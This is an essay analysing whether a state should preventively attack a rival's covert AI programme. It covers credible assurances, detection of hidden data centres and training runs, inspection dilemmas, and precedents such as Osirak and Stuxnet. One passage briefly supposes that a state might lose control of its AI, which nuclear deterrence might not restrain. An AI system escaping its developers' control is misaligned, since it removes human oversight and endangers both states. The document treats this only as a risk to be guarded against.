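### What B could promise

Patell and Guest apply the commitment problem to a future in which the United States has a decisive advantage. They call it "trampling" to use that advantage to threaten a rival's survival, and they examine how Washington could convince others that it would not do so.

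They find two difficulties in particular. First, a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a state that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Second, intentions change, since a different government may take over, or the same leaders may want more once they can have it. Nobody has ever held such power, so a record of moderation under ordinary conditions is weak evidence of how a state would use it.

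A public promise would put America's reputation at risk, but American voters might not punish a president for profiting from a broken promise to an adversary, and other states might no longer be able to punish the United States. Spending heavily to show good faith doesn't work either, because an aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack than a peaceful one, so it would be willing to spend just as much.

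A deposit that the state loses if it breaks its word is more promising. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But it is hard to say how many chips would be enough, and a state with overwhelming power might take them back by force.

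The United States could also try to make trampling impossible. It might build AI systems that lack the necessary abilities or refuse to use them, or weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. But developers can't reliably make models refuse, and a model that seems harmless could still contribute to research that leads to a new weapon or to a successor without the same limits.

More ordinary measures include keeping up diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and appointing officials known for restraint. Congress could also demand more say over first strikes and covert action. Patell and Guest think that each measure would probably be inadequate alone but that several together might be enough.

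B's secrecy rules out most of these assurances. A guarantee about the AI systems A knows of is not much use if A suspects there are others, and B cannot offer chips as a deposit while denying that they exist. So the claim that B cannot make a credible promise is stronger for a covert programme than for an open one. Before considering an attack, A could therefore ask B to disclose the site and let outsiders examine it. A refusal would not prove that B was planning aggression, because disclosure could expose B's technical secrets and show A what to hit.

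Assurances do not have to be perfect, either. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to gain one, and whether it would use one against them. A rival with those doubts might need only modest reassurance to decide against war. Complete reassurance is hardest when the rival is certain of the danger, and A's evidence about B does not support such certainty.

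B might also lose control of its AI. Its promises would then give A no assurance, however sincere they were, and the threat of nuclear retaliation might not deter the AI. A would have serious reason to worry, but B would be in danger too, so A could share its evidence and propose that both take precautions. A would also have to explain why its own programme was safe enough to continue, and it would not be very convincing if it attacked B over this risk while racing ahead itself.

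### The last chance to act

Even if everything so far is true, A can only use its last chance if it knows when that is. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that there is no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack, and that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war. B could improve a model after its training run ends, or train another from it, so the end of the run may not be a useful deadline. If CNAS is right that AGI may not arrive at a single observable moment, there may be no point of completion for A to act before.

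Without a clear deadline, the argument tends to favour attacking earlier. A can never be sure that next month will be soon enough, so it has a reason to act this month, and it would have had the same reason a year ago. Taken far enough, this reasoning would justify attacking B's first large data centre long before B had trained anything dangerous in it. The claim that there is no time to consult other states has the same weakness, because it also depends on a deadline that A can't identify.

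A could also respond after B finished, by stealing the model, developing its own, protecting its networks and making its nuclear forces harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand whatever course AI takes, by making its AI industry more resilient, developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces and keeping its options open. The paper does not present this as a way to win the race or slow it down. Such preparations would not protect A against a decisive and permanent advantage, but they would help against most lesser ones, and A could start on them without knowing when B will finish.

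B can anticipate this reasoning, and if it expects A to attack before its model is ready, it has a reason to hurry, hide the work better or weaken A's ability to attack. Mueller lists preventive attacks on an adversary's offensive capabilities as one way a state might protect its AI programme, but warns that they could lead to a major war. A's belief that it must act early could therefore lead B to believe that it must act early against A.

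### Which state is more likely to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied how likely states are to go to war for reasons like these. Clark, in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter about AI research, quotes the four variables in their framework:

- the kind of shift in power that a state expects
- how well different preventive strategies would work
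- what those strategies would cost
- how inevitable the state thinks conflict with its rival is, including conflict through extreme demands once the rival is stronger.

The worked example accounts for the size and speed of the shift in power and the cost of war, but not for the chance that an attack would fail to stop the programme. It also assumes that B would use its new strength against A, which a real government would have to judge. If A thought that B would probably leave it alone, preventing even a large shift in power might not be worth a war.

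Burdette and Demelash used three scenarios to explore how pressure for preventive action might lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The revised abstract of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* repeats both findings. The conclusion that war is unlikely is a judgement based on hypothetical cases rather than a measured frequency, and other writers judge differently. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range of estimates and Burdette and Demelash at the low end.

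The risk rises if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the change will be rapid and whoever builds it first will stay ahead. Slow adoption would lower the risk, because states that had fallen behind would feel they had time to recover. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare but could also make them readier to attack.

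Relative strength probably explains part of the difference between the two motives. A state that already has AGI may expect to win with few losses, and it has a definite advantage to lose. A state that is behind would have to act on a forecast and attack a rival that may already be stronger. This fits Levy's observation that weaker states seldom wage preventive war against rivals that are pulling ahead.

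The fait accompli argument suits a state that fears a rival's monopoly. It poorly fits the attack that Burdette and Demelash consider more likely, in which state A already has AGI and attacks state B to stay ahead. If B succeeded in building AGI, A would lose its monopoly and B would gain the means to resist it, but A would not be helpless, because it would have a comparable model. On present figures, the United States is more likely than China to hold such a lead. An American government that attacked to keep it could not honestly claim to be escaping Chinese domination, and the attack would give China good evidence that it should fear an American monopoly.

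## What outsiders can detect of a covert AI programme

State A's case for acting depends on facts that B wants to keep from it. "Detecting a programme" could mean establishing any of four things, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. B has a large computing site.
2. The site runs AI and not some other kind of computing.
3. The AI work is the training or use of a frontier model, one close to the best that anyone has built.
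4. The model is capable enough to threaten A.

Satellites are good at finding large buildings but can't help assess software, so technical evidence becomes scarcer further down the list. A human source can sometimes know about a later item without knowing the earlier ones. An engineer in B, for example, might know exactly what the model can do but not which city its chips are in. In the hypothetical case, A has solid evidence of the site and knows of chip purchases that suggest AI. Its only evidence about the model is a source's claims, which it cannot check.

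### Finding a large computing site

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so a large data centre needs conspicuous cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes massive chillers as a key feature that reveals large sites in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as an independent check because permits and company publications are not reliable enough on their own.

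Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how small a site can be before these methods fail. They measure size in H100-equivalents, with one equal to the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks too large for its building. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment resembles what hospitals and hotels use.

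The 10-megawatt limit comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a single study cannot establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also assume at first that nobody is hiding the site. They conclude that if a state is hiding it, outsiders cannot rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

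Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest known site, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so a hidden site of 100,000 would have about 7% of its capacity. B could do a lot with that but would be far behind the leaders in compute. Epoch AI has also published a figure of 1,246 megawatts for Colossus 2's computing hardware, compared with the 946 in its ranking. The difference may reflect new equipment rather than an error, but an analyst who saw a similar difference in estimates of B's site would have trouble telling which it was.

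Satellites can also detect exhaust from the power plants that supply data centres. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) describes how TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument, measured exhaust from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, which is about 1.5 kilometres from the plant. TEMPO covers the contiguous United States, so it could help someone find an American site but not a Chinese one. It also detects only that gas is being burned, not what the electricity is used for.

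### Counting chips

Outsiders can also count chips. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and their sales leave records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden site. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, however. Epoch AI had located the sites of only about 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

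Smuggling makes the count much less certain for China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all China's compute. The lower figure is close to what indictments and press investigations document directly. The ends of the range differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, nearly enough to fill Colossus 2, one of the largest AI sites in the world. A government could therefore study the smuggling as carefully as Epoch AI did and still be unsure about that many chips.

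Detection looks more likely if the rivals cooperate. *Introducing Plan A*, by a research group called the AI Futures Project, proposes an agreement between the United States and China under which auditors would use chip companies' customer records to trace hardware to its final location. The group estimates that auditors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Missing 1.5% of 20.2 million chips would still leave about 300,000 hidden. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the same plan, say that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in data centres large enough to declare. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group calls its modelling of covert projects a best guess and says that members of the team had different intuitions about it.

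State A has no such agreement with B and cannot send auditors to B's chip buyers, but it can combine several methods. If satellites, chip records and human sources each had a 40% chance of exposing a site, and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed about 78% of the time. In practice they would not be fully independent, because a government that keeps secrets well from spies is probably careful about purchasing records too. Koopmanschap and Barten say the true limit depends on what intelligence agencies can do with all their methods together, which is hard to judge from public information.

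### Whether the site runs AI

A building with heavy cooling and a large power supply may hold no AI chips. Al Jazeera used satellite images to follow a site in Inner Mongolia called Galaxy Campus, which turned from farmland and a small village into a huge complex in about 15 months. Its developer says it could eventually hold a million AI processors. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني* ("Chinese Stargate"), which reports the investigation, notes that the site's real capacity depends on getting advanced chips and the power to run them. The satellite images can't show what that capacity is.

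Electricity use is also a poor way to tell AI from other industry. Koopmanschap and Barten list aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines among the businesses that draw large, steady loads around the clock. US officials identified 137 cryptocurrency sites, at least one as large as 500 megawatts. Data centres that store ordinary business records have steady loads too.

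Statistical screening can reduce the number of sites that need close investigation. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) uses a program trained on data centres with public evidence of AI use to score other data centres by how closely they resemble them. The others are classed as "unlabelled" rather than "non-AI" because a site may do AI work without leaving public evidence. A high score means that a site is more likely than average to be doing AI work, which is only a reason to examine it more closely.

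Paperwork can be more informative than photographs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips, so its suppliers' documents could reveal it. Sometimes the rival's own files contain the evidence. According to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, Bloomberg found Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, listed in filings to Chinese regulators in November 2026. Nobody has yet explained how the chips got there.

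Someone other than the owner may also be using a site. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre can fail to reveal its users, because some rental deals are secret. If B's government rented space in a commercial site, A could photograph the building every day and see only what looked like an ordinary business.

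### Whether it trains or runs a frontier model

During training, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, and power use rises and falls with it. Answering users' questions produces no such regular pattern, because requests arrive at different times and vary in length.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that looks for the rhythm of AI training in readings from a power meter at the edge of a site. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so the program uses a method from sonar for tracking a drifting signal. In simulations where the operator was not hiding anything, it detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

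If that 1% applied separately to every five-minute reading, a site that trained nothing would set off about three false alarms a day. The program did much better with a full day's readings, detecting at least 87% of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, even against the most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested. However, their data were synthetic, and any other machinery with a similar cycle would also set off the alarm.

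A also has no meter at B's site. Methods that get even closer to the chips are accurate too, but A would find them even harder to use. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 97% success rate for a probe clamped to the cables that feed a single chip. These tools are for inspectors whom B has let in, and satellite images can't replace them.

The distinction between training a model and running one is less useful now that post-training takes up so much compute, because a model attempting practice tasks does the same computation as one serving customers. A site could spend most of its time producing these attempts and send them elsewhere to update the weights, so evidence that it only runs a model would not show that it is harmless.

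Chip counts give A an upper limit on how much training B could have done. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If B had 100,000 of them and used 40% of their capacity for 90 days, they would perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In that time, B could not have trained a model that needed ten times as many. But A could not tell from the chip count whether B had used all those operations to train one model, divided them among fifty experiments or used them to forecast the weather.

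### How capable the model is

Outsiders can tell little about what a model can do without running it. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published results from its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, which OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, so it may overstate what they could do to a real company. Still, going from no successes to no failures within a few model releases is a large change, and the institute could measure it only because it could run the models itself.

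Four days later, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. A foreign intelligence service could have known the location of every chip the two companies own and still have missed this. The government's behaviour was a better clue. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, an article in The Record, reports that on December 2 the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer standards.

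From Beijing's point of view, American companies had built models with an alarming ability, and Washington knew before China did. The companies then chose to disclose the discovery, but not the methods. B would have no obligation to do the same.

Outsiders can also overestimate a model's capabilities. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, apparently cheap model, commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment" and American technology shares fell sharply. Later analysis found that simple extrapolation from earlier trends could have predicted the model's performance. A's task is harder, because anyone could download and test DeepSeek's model, while A has never seen the one it is trying to judge.

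### People and communications

People who work on the programme are A's best source on how capable B's AI is. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, argues that AI will make human sources more important by flooding other channels with disinformation and noise. Intercepted messages could also describe or contain test results, but they could mislead like any other document. Staff may exaggerate results to please their superiors, and B may plant messages for A to find.

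*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that the researchers who matter to frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands. That is few enough for an intelligence service to notice if a group of them changed jobs at the same time or stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. A similar disappearance would be weaker evidence today, because AI companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons.

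The more people know a secret, the more likely one of them is to reveal it. If each of 500 staff had a 0.2% chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. With 50 staff, it would be under 10%. This simplified example suggests why automating AI research could make a covert programme harder to detect. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research by the time any agreement to restrict it takes effect, and they are much harder to notice than human researchers because they don't change jobs or defect.

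A leak may also be false, because A's single source may be honest but badly informed, or may be telling A what it wants to hear. Invented testimony helped mislead American intelligence about Iraq's weapons programmes.

### Why AI is harder to track than uranium

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over AI inspectors because a bomb needs material that nobody can copy. A state must produce enriched uranium or plutonium in specialised plants, and inspectors can weigh what enters and leaves to check whether any is missing. When a rival state copies its model's weights, the originals stay where they are, so a similar check would not reveal the copy.

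The same AI hardware serves both civilian and military purposes. Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit* describes how Chang Guang, a Chinese satellite company, trained a model to interpret satellite images, including pictures of aircraft, warships and bases. The training needed only 16 Nvidia chips, of a type made for legal sale in China at the time. Iran bought a satellite formerly in the company's network and used it to observe American bases before attacking them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* notes that nobody has shown that Iran's satellite used the model. Although the case is therefore weak evidence that AI helped Iran's attacks, it is good evidence that a company can train a model with military uses on hardware far too small for a satellite to find.

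A developer can also improve a model without a bigger site, by giving it more post-training, connecting it to better tools or letting it spend longer on each problem, so A can't tell even roughly how good B's models are just from the existence of a large site.

Compute is nevertheless the best thing to watch. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls it one of the most promising areas for checking what developers are doing, partly because every frontier model needs it. Scher observes that chips and data centres are the only ingredient of AI research with a notable physical presence. He also cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the technical advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could find every group of eight chips in the world. However, many ideas that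 work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers have to test the promising ones at a scale that is easier to notice.

### Falling compute requirements

Governments that want a warning of dangerous AI could agree to watch every training run above a fixed amount of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed treaties that would ban runs above a set limit. The limits range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a thousandfold difference. Any fixed limit becomes somewhat less useful each year as developers learn to get the same result with less compute.

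Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or about 169-fold over two years. If the compute needed for training fell equally fast, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 590 in two years, and a limit meant to catch it would have to be 169 times lower.

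Training compute probably doesn't fall that fast. Epoch AI's figure is for the cost of running a model to achieve the score, not the compute needed to train it. Running costs also fall when chips get cheaper, when companies cut their prices, and when developers distil a large model into a small one, but someone has to train the large model first. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) is a better guide to training. It estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the requirement would halve three times in two years, from 100,000 chips to 12,500.

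| How fast training compute falls | Reduction after two years | Chips needed, if 100,000 are needed today |
|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 100,000 |
| Halves every eight months | 8-fold | 12,500 |
| Falls as fast as the cost of running a model | 169-fold | About 590 |

Even the slower decline would bring the project close to the 10,000 H100-equivalents at which satellite detection starts to become unreliable. Better hardware also makes detection harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the growth in chips' computing per watt at about 1.6-fold a year. After two years at that rate, a 10-megawatt site could hold about 26,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

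How much this should worry A depends on what it fears. If A fears a fixed ability, such as breaking into power grids, then a dangerous programme could be hidden in more places every year. If A fears that B will gain a decisive lead, a small hidden site is a poor way for B to get one, because B has to stay ahead of rivals who benefit from the same savings and have more chips. The fait accompli argument concerns a decisive lead, so it mostly applies to large programmes, which A has the best chance of finding.

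### Inspections and the fear of spying

B could let inspectors in, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, explains why states seldom agree to this. A state needs to see enough to know whether its rival is complying with a deal, but the same access can expose weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later war. A therefore has a minimum access it will accept, and B has a maximum it will allow. If A's minimum exceeds B's maximum, no agreement is possible, even if both would prefer mutual restraint to an arms race. The paper's online appendix extends the model to the case in which both sides may arm, as A and B would with AI, and the main results still hold.

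The test-ban talks of 1963 illustrate the problem. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake, so a ban on all tests required some visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year while the United States asked for seven. The United States had originally wanted between 10 and 20, according to *84.30 Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties* (Brac, 1984). The two sides never agreed on a number, other disagreements also remained, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

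Daley stresses that neither three nor seven inspections a year was a scientifically determined number. If there had been 70 unexplained tremors in a year, three inspections would have covered about 4% of them and seven would have covered 10%, so cheating would have been possible either way. Each government had made a political judgement about how much doubt and how much spying it could tolerate. Opponents of a ban could always describe a way of cheating that inspectors might miss, and demand more inspections.

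Daley thinks AI would make this dispute worse. Suppose the United States and China agreed to declare every training run above a certain size. To check China's declarations, for example, the United States might need to know how many chips China has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The United States could then work out how quickly China can expand its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Better analysis, including by AI, would let the United States detect more violations but also extract more secrets from the same data. China would respond by sharing less, and the United States would become more suspicious and ask for more, so a technical improvement could leave the two sides further from a deal.

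Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe assess how severely this trade-off affects a technology by how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is built into the rest of the economy. Daley cites their contrast between missiles in fixed silos, which outsiders can identify and count from a distance, and biotechnology, where one fermenter could produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. An inspector would have to go inside to find out which, and would see valuable commercial processes there. Nuclear technology is easier to monitor because its equipment is distinctive and confined to a narrow part of the economy. AI's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and the technology is deeply built into the economy. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control.

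One proposal is for leading states and companies to form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example through special hardware or marks that outsiders can verify. This could reduce suspicion about participants' sites. It would help less with a rival state's secret site, since a government that hides a programme is unlikely to label it.

Daley is somewhat more hopeful about large training runs than the phrase "dead zone" suggests. A training site is large and fixed like a missile silo, but has many possible uses like the fermenter, so outsiders can find it more easily than they can tell what it does. He accepts that compute is only a warning sign of capability and would need regular revision. He proposes designing monitoring to show whether a state is complying while revealing as little else as possible, and letting the inspected side check what left the building. He admits that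 nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

Threats to attack suspicious sites make both innocent and guilty states less willing to allow inspections. American officials would probably not show Chinese inspectors around a laboratory that Beijing had threatened to bomb, whatever was inside.

Inspections would also have to be quick. Daley notes that a system that detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model gives information but no warning. B may be only a few months from finishing training, so if A and B argued over access for as long as the test-ban talks lasted, B would have its model well before the argument ended.

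## What earlier attacks on suspected weapons programmes show

Governments have attacked suspected weapons programmes several times without waiting for inspectors or negotiators to finish. The best-documented targets were nuclear programmes. A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in a reactor's fuel, or enriched uranium, which states usually make in centrifuges that spin uranium gas to concentrate the rare kind of atom a bomb requires. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects reactors and enrichment plants under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

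### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed a research reactor at Osirak, near Baghdad. France had sold the reactor to Iraq, and it had not yet started running. The raid lasted under two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

Israel knew where the Osiraq reactor was, because Iraq had bought it openly. Israel also had some reason to suspect that the reactor was meant for weapons, since Saddam Hussein had said in 1975 that the purchase was a first step towards an Arab atomic bomb. The amount of plutonium Iraq could make there was much less certain. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, collected estimates that differed eightfold. The most sophisticated kind of bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium, so the estimates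 imply very different times to make enough for one.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

The CIA figure dates from 1983, after the raid. The US Congressional Research Service was even more sceptical. It thought Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to produce enough material for one bomb, even if it had evaded every inspection.

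Reiter makes a strong case that Iraq could not have made a bomb at Osirak unnoticed. French technicians worked at the reactor continuously, and IAEA inspectors would have visited every two to four weeks. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times and use extra fuel, which France supplied and could cut off. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, was among those who doubted that inspections would work, and critics pointed out that Iraq had kept inspectors out for some months after an Iranian air raid in 1980. But some French technicians stayed during those months, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

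Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam would have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust. Other governments did not accept this justification. Twelve days after the raid, the Security Council condemned it in *Resolution 487* (1981) as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The Council noted that Iraq belonged to the NPT and had satisfied its inspectors, while Israel had not joined the treaty, and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. All fifteen members voted in favour, including the United States. But the resolution imposed no penalty on Israel, and American opinion later shifted. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier.

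### Whether the Osirak raid slowed Iraq down

After the raid, Saddam released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from prison and told him that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel. By Reiter's figures, the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq also made the programme secret. It stayed in the NPT so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while it worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000 more, and Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. The Gulf War ended that effort. American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites during the war but missed others, partly because the United States did not know they existed.

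Jeremy Tamsett defended Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor by arguing that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved too difficult to finish by 1991. Reiter replied that Tamsett had assumed an output of 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, more than three times even Israel's estimate. By 1991, Iraq's scientists had also not solved several bomb-design problems that they would have faced with either material.

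Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and partly agreed with Tamsett, finding that the raid pushed Iraq onto a slower and harder technical path. But she also concluded that it triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed, which brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear capability a decade later.

Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about whether Iraq was already trying to build a bomb before the Israeli raid. Reiter writes that Saddam ordered one in December 1979, but his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist whose reliability several people have attacked. The raid either helped create the danger Israel meant to remove, if Braut-Hegghammer is right, or made an existing danger larger and harder to see, if Reiter is. Iraq was also fighting Iran for most of the 1980s, which gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb,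 so nobody can say how much of the programme's growth the raid caused. There is better evidence that Israel and everyone else lost sight of the programme.

Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* uses Osirak to illustrate what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which a state's attack succeeds militarily but leaves it less secure in the long run.

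### Iraq, 2003

Inspectors who entered Iraq after the Gulf War discovered how much Saddam had hidden, which made his later denials hard to believe. By 2002 the American government was saying that he had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear programme. In an estimate that October, its intelligence agencies expressed high confidence in most of this, although the State Department's analysts disagreed about the nuclear programme.

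The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 with Britain and a few other allies. President George W. Bush had argued that America should act against emerging threats before they were fully formed. His government called this pre-emption, but the argument was preventive. The formal legal case relied mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions. The United States and Britain sought a new resolution but withdrew it when they could not get enough support. France, Germany and Russia opposed the war, and the UN Secretary-General later called it illegal. The Security Council had condemned the Osirak raid but did not condemn the invasion, and the United States and Britain could each have vetoed a resolution that did.

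The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no stocks of the banned weapons. Senaratne and Mahingoda, in *Critical Analysis of the Eroding Threshold*, call the main claims behind the war falsehoods. The claims were false, but some officials who repeated them probably believed them. A sincere mistake is the more worrying possibility for A. The United States went to war over weapons that did not exist even though it had far more information about Iraq than A has about B, including reports from inspectors who had worked there for years.

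### Al-Kibar, 2007

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. According to Fuhrmann, it contained a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help and that had not yet begun operating. Syria then bulldozed the remains, apparently to stop inspectors and others from learning more about them.

American officials said in 2008 that they were highly confident that the building Israel had bombed in Syria was a reactor. They had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had not found the other facilities Syria would need to make a bomb. Before the attack, Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site. Bush recalled in his memoirs that the mission would have been easy, but that bombing a sovereign country "with no warning or announced justification" would have caused severe blowback.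 Israel then carried out the attack itself.

The raid had few repercussions. Israel did not admit to it until 2018, so it offered no public justification before then, and few foreign leaders condemned the attack. Fuhrmann notes that some observers took this to mean that other countries secretly welcomed the result. Syria did not retaliate, and it would have had trouble explaining why it was retaliating, since it denied having a reactor.

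Al-Kibar is the clearest success among these cases, since Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor. But a civil war began there in 2011, so it is unknown what Syria might have done had peace lasted. The programme also depended on foreign help and a single known site. Israel destroyed the reactor before it held any nuclear fuel that could have contaminated the area.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. Riedl and Runge (2025) describe the United States and Israel as the suspected attackers. Whoever wrote it knew the plant's equipment in detail. The plant was known to exist, because IAEA inspectors visited it regularly and the Security Council had already demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium.

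No government took responsibility for Stuxnet, so none had to justify it. Many lawyers consider it a use of force, but as the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* notes, no state has called it one. This silence does not amount to approval, since governments may want to keep the option of similar operations for themselves, and Iran had reason to play down the damage.

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them, and by 2025 it was operating about 18,000 at Natanz and a second plant, Fordow. The sabotage caused a short delay and, as far as is publicly known, no deaths. It is the closest of these precedents to secretly corrupting a training run, because the machines kept running while their output got worse.

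### Iran, 2025 and 2026

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's governing board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement by failing to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on June 22. That war lasted twelve days. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again and began a much larger war.

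Before June 2025 the attackers knew more about Iran's nuclear material than Israel had ever known about Iraq's or Syria's. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors were visiting Iranian facilities almost daily. They estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched to about 90%. Iran's intentions were less clear. CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* notes that the IAEA had "no indication" of a systematic programme to make a weapon. The US Director of National Intelligence had testified in March 2025 that Iran was not building one.

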